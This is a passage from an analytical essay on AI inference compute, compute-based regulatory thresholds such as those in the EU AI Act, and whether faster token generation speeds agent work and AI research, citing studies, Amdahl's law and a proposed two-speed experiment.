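If the compute goes into deployment, the first AI systems as capable as people might cost more than human workers. If each task took a hundred times as much inference, the same chips could run only a hundredth as many copies. Governments and safety researchers might then have time to study such systems before the systems had much effect on the economy. Open-weight models would matter less, and stealing a model would bring less benefit, because whoever obtained the model would still have to pay for the long reasoning. The exception is someone who needs only a few answers, such as help with a chemical weapon, and can afford to spend heavily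 on each.

If the compute goes into training, the developer pays most of the cost before release. The first human-level systems could then be cheap to run and appear in large numbers at once. An open-weight release would give away the results of the reasoning, since they would be built into the model's weights. Ord also worries that a company could repeat the cycle of inference and training many times in private, without the public or governments knowing how capable its best models had become.

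### Rules that count training compute

Both scenarios are a problem for laws that identify risky models by their training compute. The EU's AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law uses 10²⁶, together with a revenue test.

In the deployment scenario, a model below the threshold might perform like one above it. Forethought's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference improves performance as much as increasing pre-training by 0.7 orders of magnitude, or about fivefold. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with about 10²⁶·⁸. This assumes that the gains continue over the whole range, and Ord acknowledges that many methods level off before that.

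In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi gives DeepSeek-R1 as a real case. He estimates that its training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the EU threshold, yet it matched o1's reported performance. OpenAI has not disclosed o1's training compute, so the comparison does not prove that R1 matched a model above the threshold.

The EU threshold covers inference used inside training. Recital 111 of the Act lists synthetic data generation, along with pre-training and fine-tuning, among the activities whose computation counts, and Ord reads the rule the same way. Including this inference can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. By the standard formula, pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold of 10²⁵. Generating about three trillion tokens of training data with a model of that size would make up the difference. The formula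 leaves out attention, which might bring pre-training alone to the threshold.

Even if the compute is counted, a company can keep a model secret, because the EU's duties apply only when it places the model on the European market. Distillation creates another gap because, as Caparelli Piochi notes, a small student model can inherit a teacher's abilities while its own training stays below the compute threshold. He suggests requiring developers to disclose where such training data came from.

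Ord does not conclude that governments should abandon compute thresholds. The most capable models will probably still need a great deal of training compute, and they benefit from longer reasoning too. He considers adding a second, lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ operations, for models trained to use long reasoning. That would cover more of these models but make the rules more complicated. Regulators could also rely more on tests of what a model can do with a large inference budget. The EU's AI Office can already classify a model as risky based on its capabilities, and the code of practice under the Act requires developers to account for inference compute.

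Caparelli Piochi would go further and make developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can select, then test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. This could work for a model that customers reach through the developer's own service, but not for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads one can set a larger budget.

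## Whether faster generation brings faster progress

Long reasoning takes time as well as money. An agent that writes ten million output tokens one after another needs about 56 hours at 50 tokens per second and 2.8 hours at 1,000. The fast services that appeared in 2026 could therefore speed up progress even without better models, but they will change little if agents and their users mostly wait for things other than tokens.

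### How much thinking fits before a deadline

At 50 tokens per second, a single stream produces 180,000 tokens an hour, and at 1,000 it produces 3.6 million. Brown notes in his Stanford slides that a chain of thought is inherently serial, so latency, the wait for a result, eventually becomes a bottleneck. Latency hardly mattered when o1 worked for seconds, but on a job that takes two and a half days, a faster service can save most of that time.

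*ARE* (Andrews, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing the same model at two speeds. Its benchmark, Gaia2, puts an agent in a simulated environment of apps, and some tasks require action at particular moments. In one condition, the simulated clock advanced by the time the model took to generate its response. In the other, every action took one second. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 8.2% when its thinking time counted and 26.7% when it did not. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort went from 0% to 34.4%. Long reasoning improved GPT-5's decisions, but when thinking time counted, they came too late to be useful.

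No real service responds in one second regardless of how long the model thinks, so the second condition shows the most that speed could add. The tasks were also short, and the models are now old. The result is good evidence that speed matters when a deadline is minutes away, but it provides little evidence about projects that last weeks.

### The limit from everything else

Agents also run tests, load web pages and start experiments. Suppose the ten-million-token project includes five hours of such work. The total time then falls from 60.6 hours to 7.8, so generating tokens 20 times as fast finishes the project only about eight times as fast. Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law:

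overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on generation, and s is the factor by which generation speeds up. In the example, f is about 92%, so even instant generation would make the project only 12 times as fast.

The share of time spent on generation varies greatly between kinds of work. Cerebras's test of professional tasks implied that it was about 88%. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026), coding agents attempted scientific tasks, such as estimating the distances of galaxies, that usually required finding and running a specialised model. Running tools took 54% to 73% of the time, leaving at most 27% to 46% for generation. The table applies Amdahl's law to these shares.

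| Share of time spent generating | Speed-up if generation is 2.5 times as fast | 20 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% (the example above) | 2.2 | 7.8 | 12.1 |
| 88% (Cerebras's professional tasks) | 2.1 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| 46% (Wiedmann and colleagues, upper end) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 27% (Wiedmann and colleagues, lower end) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Wiedmann and colleagues' agents had a single GPU and at most 20 minutes, and some tasks required training a model, so the tool share is probably higher than in most office work. But AI research also involves a lot of training and testing, so it may resemble the bottom half of the table more closely.

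Amdahl's law assumes that a faster agent does the same work and stops earlier. The agent could instead use the whole 60.6 hours and write 200 million tokens. Whether that helps depends on whether the model can use the extra thinking, and *InferenceBench* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it can. It asked three Claude 4.5 models to make a language model run more efficiently and gave them 1, 2, 4 or 8 hours. More time did not reliably improve the results, partly because long runs more often ended in a broken or invalid solution. An agent given eight times as long can run more experiments as well as write eight times as many tokens, so generating tokens eight times as fast should help no more than the extra time does. Newer models may do better, since Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress over much longer runs in METR's NanoGPT test.

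### When more agents can replace faster ones

If the ten million tokens divide into 20 independent parts, 20 agents generating 50 tokens per second each finish in 2.8 hours, the same time as one agent generating 1,000. Using the 20 slower agents is also usually cheaper, because of batching. But if half the tokens have to be generated in sequence, that half takes 28 hours however many agents are available, and the 20 agents need about 29 hours for the whole project.

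Searching a large program for security flaws is easy to divide among agents, since each can read a different file. Debugging is often harder to divide, because the result of one test determines what to try next. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues argue that problems involving reasoning, decisions and changing systems generally need more serial computation. They connect this claim to results in complexity theory about problems that are hard to split into parallel parts. But we can't tell from the theory what fraction of a real project has to be serial, and a project can often use a less efficient method that is easier to split.

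*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) applies the same idea to research. A factory with twice as many workers and machines can make twice as many robots, but two research teams that discover the same thing have produced only one discovery. Adding researchers therefore helps only if they can divide the work, learn from each other's results and combine them. AI agents have some advantages over people here because they can share code and records without a training period. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases, so they are likely to try the same things.

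Some evidence suggests that the benefit of using multiple agents depends on the model. When Andrews and colleagues replaced more of the apps in Gaia2 with separate agents, Llama 4 Maverick's results improved more with repeated attempts, but Claude 4 Sonnet gained nothing for the same number of tokens. The researchers measured success and cost rather than time, so a team of agents could still have finished sooner.

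This is why throughput determines how many projects a company can run at once, while generation speed limits how soon the longest one can finish. Suppose a company's chips produce 100,000 tokens per second in total. They can run 2,000 agents at 50 tokens per second, or at most 100 agents at 1,000, and in practice fewer because faster streams lower the total. The 2,000 slower agents are better for fixing 2,000 unrelated bugs, but a single long chain of reasoning can use only one agent at a time, so it would finish sooner on a faster one.

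Maximising throughput can reduce the amount of useful work. In an experiment on a shared server, *Late but Valuable* (2026) found that serving more requests tripled the total number of tokens per second but roughly halved the speed of each answer that involved thinking. Answers also started later. As a result, the server could generate only about 600 tokens per answer before a 45-second deadline, down from 1,500, and the share of answers with thinking that met the deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

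Quilici and colleagues suggest the highest-throughput settings for very long-running agents, arguing that latency does not matter for them. That makes sense if the customer has other work to do in the meantime, but it is a poor choice if the whole project is waiting for the agent's answer.

### Longer tasks and slower training

Generation speed also affects how quickly a developer can train the next model. In reinforcement learning, the model usually has to finish a rollout before anyone can score it. At 50 tokens per second, a 50,000-token rollout takes 17 minutes, so 1,000 training steps that each wait for one take about 12 days. If each rollout is the ten-million-token project with its five hours of tests, 1,000 steps at the same speed take nearly seven years. At 1,000 tokens per second, that falls to a little under 11 months.

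Buying more chips does not solve this problem, because extra chips let a developer run more rollouts in each step but don't make a single rollout finish much sooner. Rollouts also vary in length, so if every step waits for the longest one, the chips that handled the shorter ones may sit idle.

Developers can reduce the waiting with asynchronous updates, in which some chips generate rollouts continuously while others train the model on whichever rollouts are complete. Khatri and colleagues used an asynchronous method that sends new parameters to the generating chips even in the middle of an answer. It reached about the same performance ceiling as an alternative with more idle time, and used less compute.

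The disadvantage is that the training data come from older versions of the model. If the developer updates the model every hour, a 56-hour rollout started 56 versions ago, and the current model may no longer make the same mistakes. Short tasks also finish first, so unless the developer corrects for this, the model learns from them sooner and more often.

Another remedy is to use partial rollouts. The system stops a long rollout at a set length, saves it and continues it during the next step with the updated model, so the other rollouts no longer have to wait. But several versions of the model then produce the finished rollout, which makes it harder to work out how each version should have behaved.

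Neither remedy shortens the time from the start of a task to its reward. A developer can shorten it by paying for faster serving, or by scoring partial progress, which requires a reliable way to judge unfinished work. Amdahl's law applies here too, since an agent that spends most of a rollout running tests will not finish much sooner with faster generation. Leading developers publish little about how long their training steps take, so outsiders can't tell how much long rollouts already delay new models.

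### Queues after the code is written

Much of the evidence that generation is not the main constraint comes from software companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging. The average per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase came from company-wide trends, and the paper's main estimate of the gain from AI is smaller, at 46%.

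The company's total pull requests tripled, while the number of human reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company coped mainly by relying less on human review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also approved changes without comment more often.

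Human review was therefore a constraint, but the company could loosen it. The company still merged the extra code and did not have to reverse a larger share of its changes. He and colleagues caution that the reversal rate would not reveal every defect or show whether the program had become harder to maintain. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews, found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulty of handling so many changes. But developers may adopt AI review because their workloads are heavy, so a simple comparison of users and non-users could understate how much it helps.

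Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. They estimate that adopting three successive generations of AI tools raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%. Across four app marketplaces combined, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps did not increase.

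Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work at each later stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the work that reaches a stage and human effort there, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two start at 1 and have equal weight, the stage's output is:

output = (½ × X⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here X is the incoming work and H is the human effort. Doubling X raises output by 21%, and even unlimited X raises it by only 26%. Faster token generation would increase X, so the same limit would apply unless the company also automated the human part.

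Both studies measured the effect of using AI tools, not of running the same tool faster. They also covered ordinary software, where customers have to want the result. An agent that searches for a mathematical proof and checks it by computer waits for far fewer people.

### Fast thinkers in AI research

Speed would matter most for capability growth if it accelerated AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* predicts that, soon after AI can do this research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Faster researchers would avoid some of the coordination problems that Trammell describes, because a single agent that thinks 20 times as fast doesn't need to coordinate with others.

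In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare imaginary companies to argue that faster serial work would speed up AI research. A normal company has a year and ten million H100 chips. A slow company has fewer researchers and only a week, but it has 500 million chips, so both have about ten million chip-years of computing. Most people would expect the slow company to make much less progress. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that those people should also expect a company with a huge number of automated researchers, who fit 50 years of work into a year, to make much more progress than the normal company.

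The slow company also cannot finish any training run that takes longer than a week. To isolate the effect of thinking time, one could let its chips run all year but let its researchers work for only one week. It would probably still fall well behind the normal company, so the comparison is still somewhat persuasive.

A more serious problem is that losing time can hurt much more than gaining time helps. If X in the formula above now stands for researchers' thinking and H for experiments, cutting X to a fiftieth reduces output to about one-fortieth, while multiplying it by 50 raises output by only 26%. So someone could agree that the slow company would fail and still expect little from the fast one. However, the elasticity of 0.25 comes from ordinary software, and nobody knows whether it holds for AI research.

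Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that such a limit lies just above today's level of research effort. Computing power for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and the field did not stall for lack of labour or computing. A commenter on the essay replied that the limit may instead be the number of experiments near the largest current scale, which has not grown in the same way.

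The reply is plausible for discoveries that work, or fail, only in very large models. If a company needs most of its chips for months to train one such model, it can run few of these experiments a year, however fast its researchers think. Faster researchers could still choose these experiments better and learn more from small ones. The value of speed therefore depends heavily on how well results from small models carry over to large ones.

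Trammell points out that experiments contain steps that must happen in order, and that only technical advances such as faster chips can shorten these sequences. Faster generation would directly help experiments that consist largely of producing text, such as reinforcement learning and tests of reasoning models, but it would do little for pre-training. In METR's NanoGPT test, most of the money went to experiments, which suggests that thinking was not the scarce resource.

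In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or training compute. By their rough calculation, this requires each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the increase has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising. A one-time increase in generation speed could raise productivity at every level of capability, but the gain from each further point could remain 9%. Progress would then be faster but would not keep accelerating. For generation speed to sustain the acceleration, it would have to keep rising as models improved.

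*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly examines whether an improvement grows or shrinks from one generation of AI to the next, and lists development cycle length among the things researchers should measure. Faster rollouts could shorten that cycle. But if each cycle contributes less to the next than the one before it did, shorter cycles only make the slowdown happen sooner.

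The evidence so far does not suggest that fast generation has transformed AI research. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's research pace. METR's later estimates imply that AI alone raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, which is compatible with the system card. Neither result isolates the effect of faster generation, because Anthropic's agents also became more capable.

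### Testing one model at two speeds

OpenAI's standard and Ultrafast services for GPT-5.6 Sol would make a direct test possible, if they differ only in speed, as Cerebras says. In 48 hours of uninterrupted generation, the standard service would produce about 9 million tokens at 54 per second, and Ultrafast up to 130 million at 750. Testers could give the following the same difficult project, the same tools and the same computing budget for experiments:

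- one agent at 54 tokens per second, with a 48-hour deadline;
- one agent at 750 tokens per second, with the same deadline;
- 14 agents at 54 tokens per second that work as a team, with the same deadline;
- one agent at 54 tokens per second, with 28 days.

If the fast agent clearly beats both the single slow agent and the team, serial speed matters and adding more agents cannot replace it. If the team does as well as the fast agent, developers can mostly use cheaper, slower generation. If neither the fast agent nor the agent with 28 days does better than the slow one, the model probably cannot use more thinking on that project. If the agent with 28 days does much better but the fast agent does not, the fast agent was probably waiting for experiments or other tools.

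Each condition would need several runs. Wiedmann and colleagues found that differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for about 54% of the variation in their agents' scores, so a single run at each speed could easily lead to the wrong conclusion. Trammell proposes a related experiment in which larger and larger teams of agents work on a problem such as NanoGPT for a fixed period, to see when extra agents start duplicating each other's work.

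Reusing old runs would cost less than doing new ones. *AlphaDiana* (2026) scored the same attempts at 17 different time limits and counted correct answers that arrived late as failures. To estimate scores for a faster service, testers could divide the generation time in each record by the speedup, leave the tool time unchanged, and rescore the attempts in the same way. The result would be approximate, because an agent told that it had a faster service or a tighter deadline might plan its work differently.

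The projects should include at least one that needs large training experiments and one that needs human approval, with separate records of the time spent on generation, tools and waiting for people. Most agent benchmarks leave out the time spent waiting for people, so they would make speed look more valuable than it is in most companies. OpenAI and Anthropic could also publish how often their researchers choose the faster services for projects that last several days, and how much sooner those projects finish.
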